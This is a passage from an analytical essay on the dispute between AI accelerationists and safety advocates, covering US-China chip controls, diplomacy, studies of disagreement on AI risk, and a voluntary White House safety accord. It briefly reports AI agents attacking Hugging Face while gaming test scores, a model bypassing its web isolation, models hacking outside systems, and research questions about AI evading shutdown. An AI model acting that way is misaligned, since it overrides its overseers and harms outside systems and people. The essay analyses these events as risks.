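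These figures show a large gap on misuse but provide much less evidence about loss of control. The worst known loss-of-control incident happened at OpenAI, which publishes a lot about safety.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race. When teams had only private information, adding teams increased the danger at low levels of capability but reduced it at higher ones. A simple model can't establish how real companies would behave, but it undermines the assumption that fewer competitors always means less risk.

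Chip controls have not yet forced any Chinese developer out of the race, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba still build models within months of the frontier. If chips became much scarcer, Beijing might pool Chinese companies' chips in one national project. Washington would then have fewer developers to negotiate with, but the remaining one would answer directly to the Chinese government.

### Counting chips

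Because training frontier models takes so many chips, inspectors could check compliance with an agreement to limit AI by counting chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. They couldn't count algorithms this way. Export licensing gives officials some of the records and experience they would need for these inspections, and the tracking required by the Chip Security Act would give them more.

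Smuggling weakens this step. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips in China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 26 simultaneous training runs of 50,000 chips each. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares export bans to a large tax because they raise the price of chips, but smuggling continues as long as it is profitable enough. The post also predicts that checking chips' locations will only partly work.

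The controls may also make chips harder to count by encouraging China to replace American ones. Nvidia could build tracking into its own chips but not into Huawei's. Inspectors could still count Huawei's chips at the factory, but only if Beijing let them in. On-chip verification would use a chip's own features to check what its owner is doing. Ding argues that if this becomes a useful way to enforce an agreement, tighter controls will undermine the cooperation it needs.

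### Qian's objection and the published reply

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab criticised the link between controls and safety in her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, summarises her main claim as being that Americans hinder the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere when they treat the two as the same thing. Qian describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese colleagues, or assumed that those colleagues supported the controls. She explains why they might not by saying that "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

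Qian also argues in *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the two countries will make the world less able to withstand shared threats.

The reply is that most of what Qian observed is right but supports a different conclusion. On this view, American researchers reason that everybody wants to avoid extinction and controls reduce the spread of dangerous AI, so everybody should support controls. They overlook the question of who keeps the technology. People can agree that it is safer for fewer people to have the technology and still disagree about who should have it. The controls do reduce the risk, on this view, but Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help with them.

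The reply also argues that the United States can restrict chips and cooperate on safety at the same time, because different organisations do the two jobs. The government and the research institute RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers. The reply ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone last.

This division of labour is less convincing for Anthropic, which publicly argues for both safety talks and withholding chips from China. Amodei makes both proposals in the same essay, so a Chinese official who reads it will see both.

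The reply also concedes that stopping China from building frontier models "unnecessarily" hampers engagement, because those models did not yet seem dangerous. It proposes banning all chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with monitoring for dangerous work. The US government has since done nearly the opposite, restricting large rentals in November while still considering H200 sales case by case. The concession has become harder to defend now that Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network.

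Qian makes the stronger argument about what to tell Chinese researchers, and the reply calls her advice to people who want to work with them "fantastic". Whether the controls make an agreement with China more likely matters more than whether they should be called "safety".

### Leverage and trust

Effective altruists argued about whether chip controls make AI safer when the Trump administration began loosening them. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum member alesziegler wanted an immediate international pause if superintelligence was close, and supported selling China more chips to help bring one about. In a post, alesziegler argued that rivals must trust each other before they can agree to stop, and that chip controls make Chinese leaders more suspicious.

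alesziegler later added an argument about the terms of a deal. China is unlikely to accept a permanent second place, partly because its government blames the country's past humiliation by foreign powers on technological backwardness. A realistic agreement would therefore set the same ceiling for both countries. The further ahead the United States is, the more it would have to give up to accept that ceiling, so successful controls could make American politicians less willing to sign.

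Supporters of controls reply that a country gets a treaty by making the alternative worse for the other side, and that China would have less reason to stop racing if it had equal compute. They would relax the controls in exchange for concessions in an agreement, not before one. They also point out that the controls have been in place since 2022, so lifting them now would not fully restore the trust they damaged.

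The reply about leverage is sound if Washington wants a deal. A government that plans to race gets no safety benefit from its bargaining position, and under Trump the United States has shown no interest in a pause. But alesziegler's argument has the same weakness, because Chinese trust cannot produce a pause that the American president opposes.

### A lead that frightens China

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report on what Chinese leaders might do if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. They could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the projects before the American advantage became permanent. Taiwan is especially sensitive because it makes most of the world's advanced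 chips.

Bauschard's objection becomes more serious the better the controls work, whereas most other objections are that they don't work. It applies most directly to the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants. A six-month lead is probably too short for the safety work Amodei has in mind, but a two-year lead might be long enough to alarm China. American companies could reduce that alarm by visibly using the lead to wait, although China would need a way to check that they weren't secretly going faster.

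Critics also say the controls speed up the race by giving China a reason to try harder. But as Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before 2022, so it did not need American restrictions to want its own industry. The controls also slow Chinese companies directly by leaving them with less compute. Ding, who expects AI to change national power slowly, worries more about the long run, when China may have chips and supply chains that future controls can't restrict. He wrote this in May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

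There is some evidence that Chinese AI development is becoming less visible to foreigners, but little evidence that chip controls are the cause. Anthropic says Chinese developers are increasingly keeping their best models private. Trivium China, a research firm, discusses reports that China's commerce ministry has talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controlling exports of model weights. Beijing has its own reasons to restrict those exports, including security. Keeping models private would also have mixed effects on safety, since outsiders would learn less about them but criminals couldn't download them.

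The Chinese government would still know a good deal about its developers' models. According to Lawfare, developers who register a generative AI service must document where their training data came from and test the model against 31 listed risks. Secrecy from foreigners would mainly make an agreement harder to check, since American inspectors would start with less information.

### Beijing's response to Amodei

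Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry was treating an executive's blog post almost as government policy, though Washington had already partly adopted the restrictions Amodei was asking for.

The state-run newspaper Global Times published Xiang Ligang's complaint about this mix of cooperation and containment, along with objections from two other Chinese researchers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that a company that describes its technology as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

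Chinese commentators had distrusted Anthropic before this. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that when the company accused Chinese developers of distilling its models, many outlets answered that Anthropic had trained its own models on data it took from the internet without permission. One dismissed the accusation as lobbying timed to help the company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

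This hostility is good evidence that Chinese officials do not accept the controls as a safety measure. It is weaker evidence about whether they will cooperate, because governments often denounce a rival in public and still negotiate with it. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

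### The Shenzhen meeting

Huang's resignation in November looked likely to end that progress. A Bloomberg columnist wrote that the scandal had ended "already faint hopes" of cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026) disagreed in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. He expected Congress or the administration to tighten the chip rules but still thought the safety talks would survive.

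MacCarthy's main reason was that China had begun to take the same dangers seriously. An international committee affiliated with China's internet regulator had just published a report on frontier AI that assessed the risks in much the same terms as Western researchers. He thought Beijing was ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and keeping AI under human control. He was not predicting good relations in order to defend export controls, which he considers "a policy of the past".

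The meeting soon tested his prediction. On 16 November the US government filed its rule against remote access. Three days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement of the dispute over chips. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that US officials had said beforehand that Trump would not raise the Nvidia affair.

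Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on the principle that, even with military AI, a human should be involved before either country launches a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He insisted competition over AI would not affect this. Trump told NBC that he and Xi also favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but "didn't get into the definition".

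MacCarthy was right that the talks would continue. New chip restrictions did not stop Xi from meeting Trump in Shenzhen that week or from agreeing to something on AI. But neither leader gave up much. They set no limit on AI capabilities and announced no inspections, and outsiders can't easily check a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. The meeting is evidence that the two countries can cooperate under chip controls when cooperation requires little of them. A slowdown would require far more of both, and nobody has yet tested whether China would discuss one while the controls remain. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

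### Cold War export controls and the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union reached a much more demanding agreement while American export controls were in force. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* describes how Washington used controls during the Cold War to secure "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union, much as Amodei wants to do with China. Western governments coordinated their restrictions through a committee called CoCom from about 1950 to 1994.

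In 1987 Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union machine tools in violation of the controls. The tools could help make quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress demanded punishment. That December Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

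The case shows that a country can restrict a rival's technology and still sign a serious agreement with it. It is weaker evidence that a treaty on chips could work. CoCom restricted computers and machine tools, while the INF Treaty limited missiles, so the Soviet Union could accept the treaty without settling the dispute over exports. An AI agreement would probably limit the same chips that Washington is withholding.

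The treaty also gives some support to alesziegler's view that rivals accept equal ceilings. Both countries accepted a limit of zero on the missiles it covered, even though the Soviet Union had more of them and destroyed 1,846 to the United States' 846. In an agreement on AI compute, the United States would have more to give up.

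## How deep the disagreement goes

How much accelerationists and safety advocates could ever agree depends on why they disagree. They make different forecasts about AI, and they may also differ in their values, their trust in governments and companies, and their financial or political interests. Evidence can change a forecast, but it rarely changes what people value, and it may not persuade someone whose income depends on the answer.

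One way to separate these four sources is to imagine changing one thing about a person and ask whether the policy they support would change too. If Amodei became certain that AI could not escape human control, he would lose his main reason for a waiting period, so his policy depends heavily on a forecast. If Huang came to believe that the risk of catastrophe was 20%, Nvidia would still make money by selling chips. These answers are partly guesswork, but researchers have studied the role of forecasts and values more directly.

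### Forecasts and causes

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each argument into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In the 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions, they looked for the premises at the root of the disagreement.

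Claims about causes made up 40.1% of these roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values only 11.1%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, are a typical pair. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

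Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a text may not show a conflict of values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises they listed. But the method did find such conflicts in a small sample of disagreements about AI companions, where about a third were about values. The podcast's guests also tend to talk about technology, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them.

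### An experiment in persuasion

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, to see whether people who disagree about AI risk could persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which had 22 participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

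For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
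| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small shift in the worried group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result either.

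The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics more, and a negative one would reassure the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

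Cruxes closed little of the gap, partly because the groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics asked for, but METR found that the agents were mainly pursuing better test scores, so a sceptic could reasonably change their view only a little.

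The two groups agreed much more about the long term. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. They differed mainly on timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

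These dates reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants put more faith in theoretical arguments with several steps, and their starting point was that many large animals died out after humans arrived. A few years of evidence about AI may not change these habits.

The sceptics were not a sample of accelerationists. One said that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster. People with low estimates can therefore want precautions that Huang or Andreessen would reject. The experiment was also small and took place before AI was doing much AI research. Koçak and colleagues' later, larger study used a different method and still supports the experiment's finding that moral conflict is not the main cause of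 the dispute.

### A break-even sum

Simple arithmetic can test how much values matter. Suppose that only deaths among people now alive count, and that every death counts equally. Delaying advanced AI for a year costs lives because cures arrive later, but it may make extinction less likely. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay is worthwhile if

cut in extinction risk > lives lost to the delay ÷ 8.2 billion.

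If the delay leads to 60 million deaths, it must cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Close to 60 million people die each year from all causes, so using that figure means assuming that AI would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. If the delay leads to 6 million deaths, the threshold falls to 0.07 points.

The table shows what share of the total risk a year's delay must remove. It treats the two groups' final estimates of existential catastrophe as if they were estimates of extinction.

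| Extinction risk without the delay | If the delay costs 60 million lives | If it costs 6 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (worried group) | 3.7% of the risk | 0.4% |
| 10% (bottom of Hubinger's range) | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7.3% |
| 0.12% (sceptical group) | Impossible | 61% |

Every row assumes the same moral values. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept a year's delay if the safety work done in that time removes a small part of the danger, while someone who puts it at 0.12% should refuse the delay if it costs 60 million lives, even if it removes all the danger. Two people who care equally about every life can therefore support opposite policies.

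Other forecasts matter besides the size of the risk. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to make superhuman AI reliable. If the first year of that work achieves almost nothing, a one-year delay could fail the test even for someone who puts the risk at 20%, while a longer delay might pass.

Values make the most difference to people who think the risk is small but above zero. Counting a trillion future people as well as the living would lower the first threshold from 0.7 to about 0.006 percentage points. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would then accept a year's delay that removed only a twentieth of that risk. Someone who puts it at exactly zero would still reject the delay, because there would be no risk to reduce. Verdon's estimate of "zero or near zero" is compatible with either position.

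### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make AI risk an academic subject, published a more elaborate version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which also counts only people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

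Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it now then gives people longer lives on average than never building it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

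The 97% comes from comparing "now" with "never" and is not an acceptable level of risk. It treats a 3% chance of a 1,400-year life as equal in value to a normal life. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this.

Those models also include the option of waiting while safety improves. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch immediately. At higher risks the best delay is typically a few years, and it can be longer if safety work is slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means finishing the system quickly and then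 pausing for months or a few years before full use.

His concern for living people can lead to anything from an immediate launch to a permanent ban, depending on forecasts of the risk and of safety progress, so his values alone do not favour speed.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a pause of a year or two. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assigns everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Across 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number.

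Old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting, so a healthy 25-year-old and a dying 80-year-old could agree on every forecast and moral principle and still want different launch dates. Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One critic in the online discussion of the paper expected people to quote its calculation in support of speed, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that he would not endorse this way of valuing lives as a complete view and was examining a complicated ethics one part at a time.

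### Who would reject the sum

Some people would refuse to weigh the gains against the risks at all. A company that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it, and someone who thinks this violates those people's rights can object even if the average person gains. An accelerationist can similarly argue that the state has no right to withhold a cure from a dying person.

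Others would object to the probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, and gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possible stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a single figure hides how little the player knows. If a year's delay might cut extinction risk by anything from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, the range includes the 0.7-point threshold, so the calculation gives no answer.

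Safety advocates disagree most deeply with people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Vox describes an e/acc manifesto that plays down the danger of extinction by comparing AI to a new branch of evolution. It argues that human intelligence would never have appeared if our ancestors had feared such branches. Someone who believes this could see replacing people with machines as progress, and might not change their policy even if they thought the risk was high.

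Only part of the movement seems to hold this view. According to Vox, mainstream accelerationism mostly combines great optimism about AI with a libertarian attitude to regulation. Davidov and Huang promise benefits to people, so they have reason to care about a disaster that would kill those people.

### Trust

Sacks and Amodei both fear that governments could use AI to control their citizens. In early 2026 Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, as Vox recounts. Amodei had good reason to distrust the government, but a few months later he still wanted it to have the power to block dangerous models because he considers an uncontrolled AI the larger danger.

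If Sacks trusted regulators completely, he could no longer argue that safety tests are a route to censorship, and he might accept some compulsory testing. But he would probably not adopt Amodei's whole plan, because he would still see little evidence of an imminent catastrophe and think that liability gives companies enough reason to be careful.

Safety advocates disagree about whether to trust AI companies. In February Anthropic abandoned a pledge to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. According to Vox, the company blamed competition and the lack of regulation. People who had accepted Anthropic's approach because of that pledge now had a reason to support a legal limit or a pause instead.

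Different forecasts can also produce distrust. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) studied the older dispute between people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who work on present harms such as discrimination. They argue that different estimates of the danger affect whether each group believes the other is acting in good faith. The same probably happens between accelerationists and safety advocates. Someone who puts the risk at zero needs another reason why a company would warn people about its own product, and marketing is an obvious one.

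### Rival political funds

The two sides financed competing networks of super PACs in the 2026 US midterm elections. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

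*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to Public First and barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, whereas Vox had described the $20 million as a contribution to a rival super PAC.

By late October the two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York. Stan puts the final amounts at over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

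In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans either network supported also lost.

These results are weak evidence of how voters see catastrophic risk. Observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated public anger over data centres and jobs. The spending also does not show whether donors act from belief or self-interest, because Andreessen and Amodei each hold beliefs that align with their interests.

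Hyams, who sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI regulation, thinks accelerationists began to emphasise competition with China after finding that "delay is murder" was "a political loser". If he is right, the argument about China was never their main reason, and refuting it would not change their policy. Hyams is an opponent guessing at their motives, but his claim is easy to check. An accelerationist who sincerely relies on the Chinese threat should become more willing to slow down as the American lead grows.

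### Why a view on risk does not settle a view on chips

People who agree about catastrophic risk can disagree about selling chips to China, and the reverse is also true.

| | For chip controls | Against chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Dario Amodei: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"; wants to withhold chips from China | alesziegler, a pseudonymous writer: wants an immediate international pause if superintelligence is close; would sell China more chips to help bring one about |
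| **Low risk** | No clear example; Chuck Schumer's argument for controls would fit here | Jensen Huang: 0% chance that AI ends the world by 2030; wants to sell chips to China |

People who support export controls but think the risk of catastrophe is low are the hardest to identify, because a politician can defend the controls without saying how dangerous AI is. Wilkins (2026), in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, quotes Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who called withholding chips the "best tool we have to outcompete China". Senator Elizabeth Warren likewise appealed to national security. Neither argument requires believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, though either senator may privately fear one. Wilkins doubts the security argument and thinks the controls mainly protect American economic power.

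An example shows why two people who fear AI equally can end up on opposite sides. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the United States and China race, 15% if the United States has a long lead and uses it cautiously, and 5% if the two countries agree to slow down. Without controls, suppose there is a 70% chance of a race, a 10% chance of a cautious lead and a 20% chance of an agreement. The total risk is

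0.7 × 20% + 0.1 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 16.5%.

Now suppose controls raise the chance of a cautious lead to 40%. Whether they make the world safer depends on how they affect the chance of an agreement.

| Chance of an agreement under controls | Chance of a race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 40% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 16.5% |
| 0% | 60% | 18% |

Amodei's view is closest to the first row, since he thinks a strong American position helps negotiations, and alesziegler's is closest to the last. Dividing all the catastrophe risks by 100 wouldn't change the order of the rows, so a low estimate of risk doesn't settle the disagreement either. It only makes trade and military rivalry relatively more important.

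Salib's position in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) does not fit in the table, because he sees restrictions as a means of getting a deal and so neither simply supports nor opposes the controls. He agrees with alesziegler that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but he concludes that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to win an agreement that limits both countries.

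Hyams is also hard to classify. He fears existential risk and accuses the Trump administration of inconsistency, saying it is "arming China" while warning about it. He puts most of his hope in cooperation between the United States and China.

People who fear AI disagree largely about how Beijing and Washington would behave. If alesziegler came to believe that pressure would bring China to an agreement, the argument for selling chips would be much weaker. Huang might still support selling them even if he thought AI was riskier, because his claim that America gains from Chinese dependence on its technology doesn't assume that AI is safe.

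### How opinions sort into camps

Political scientists call it sorting when people's opinions on separate questions come to line up with their group. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting makes conflicts more destructive, and point to climate change and Covid-19 as cases where division weakened the response. Sorting also leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose mixed views help each group understand the other. Rao, who makes an accelerationist case for pacing, and alesziegler could both be such validators.

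Views on AI have not fully split along party lines so far. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, and lawmakers of both parties support chip controls. People also apply the labels inconsistently. Many accelerationists regard Amodei as a leading alarmist, while Häggström has classed one of Amodei's essays as accelerationist.

The two sides differ more in their language than in their policies. Hyams quotes Andreessen's manifesto as calling people who ask for "safety" or "responsibility" "enemies" of civilisation, and Hyams calls the accelerationists' China argument "a self-serving con". Such language can also affect relations between countries. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected to Amodei's description of China as a "grave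 danger". The letter cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat.

Koçak and colleagues fear that disagreements about forecasts and causes will turn into conflicts of identity, which evidence is less able to settle. The 2023 experiment gives some reason for concern, because one of the most informative cruxes for both the worried and the sceptical participants was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. This is a sensible way to learn, but it works badly if everyone in a camp is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

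## What both sides already accept

Accelerationists and safety advocates can support the same policy without settling how dangerous AI is, but some of their agreements matter more than others. In a full agreement, both sides want the same policy for the same reason. In an overlap, they want the same policy for different reasons, and either side may drop it once its reason no longer applies. When they agree in words only, they endorse the same sentence but want different things done. One way to tell these apart is to ask what each side would want done if a company broke its promise.

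### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Huang, who wants no new laws, and Amodei, who wants several, both signed it. So did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that the signatories think frontier developers should have:

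1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
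4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

OpenAI's troubles show why a company might need more than the first two layers. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee would give such warnings two more ways to be heard, though directors can ignore them too.

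The accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but did not say when or which ones. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

| | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law |
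|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
| Who can block a model | Only the company | The government as well |
| Limit on pace | None | A waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Legal force | None | Binding on companies at or near the frontier |

Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu reads as a declaration that the job was done. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". If a signatory dismissed its auditor, Sacks would presumably leave it to customers and the courts, while Amodei would want the government to step in. The two men agree that companies should have these controls, but despite the accord's wording, they do not agree on whether anyone should enforce them.

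Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is complying with the accord. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the accord had called for similar steps across the industry. But Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed, so the accord probably had little influence on that decision, and Anthropic's conduct is not evidence that the other five signatories are complying. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in November do not count as compliance either, because none of the four layers limits a company's pace.

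### The US–China hotline

Four days before the signing, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to contact each other about AI incidents. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". Economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

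If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital network, Beijing could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington would not stop the agents, but it might keep Chinese officials from retaliating for an accident. The attack on Hugging Face makes this scenario plausible.

Both sides accept the AI hotline between the US and China. It is useful even to someone who thinks AI could never kill everyone, which may be why Trump accepted it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Amodei applauded the hotline as a step towards the international coordination he wants.

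The channel also places few demands on anyone. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The announcements leave open what counts as an incident and whether either country must report one. A government that used the channel honestly might have to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model. American accelerationists would have more reason to object if the calls exposed companies' secrets or led to talks about limiting what those companies build.

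### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories include Verdon, the founder of e/acc; the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development; and Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

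The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The last accusation covers two opposite complaints, that Anthropic wants too much regulation and that it wants too little. Verdon fears that Anthropic will use regulation to lock other companies into safety requirements, according to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

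The statement contains no policy proposal, so its signers agree only on its wording. If Anthropic closed, PauseAI would turn to OpenAI and Google, while Verdon would probably be happy to see those companies go faster. Signers also did not have to believe that AI could escape human control, because the statement attributes that warning to Anthropic.

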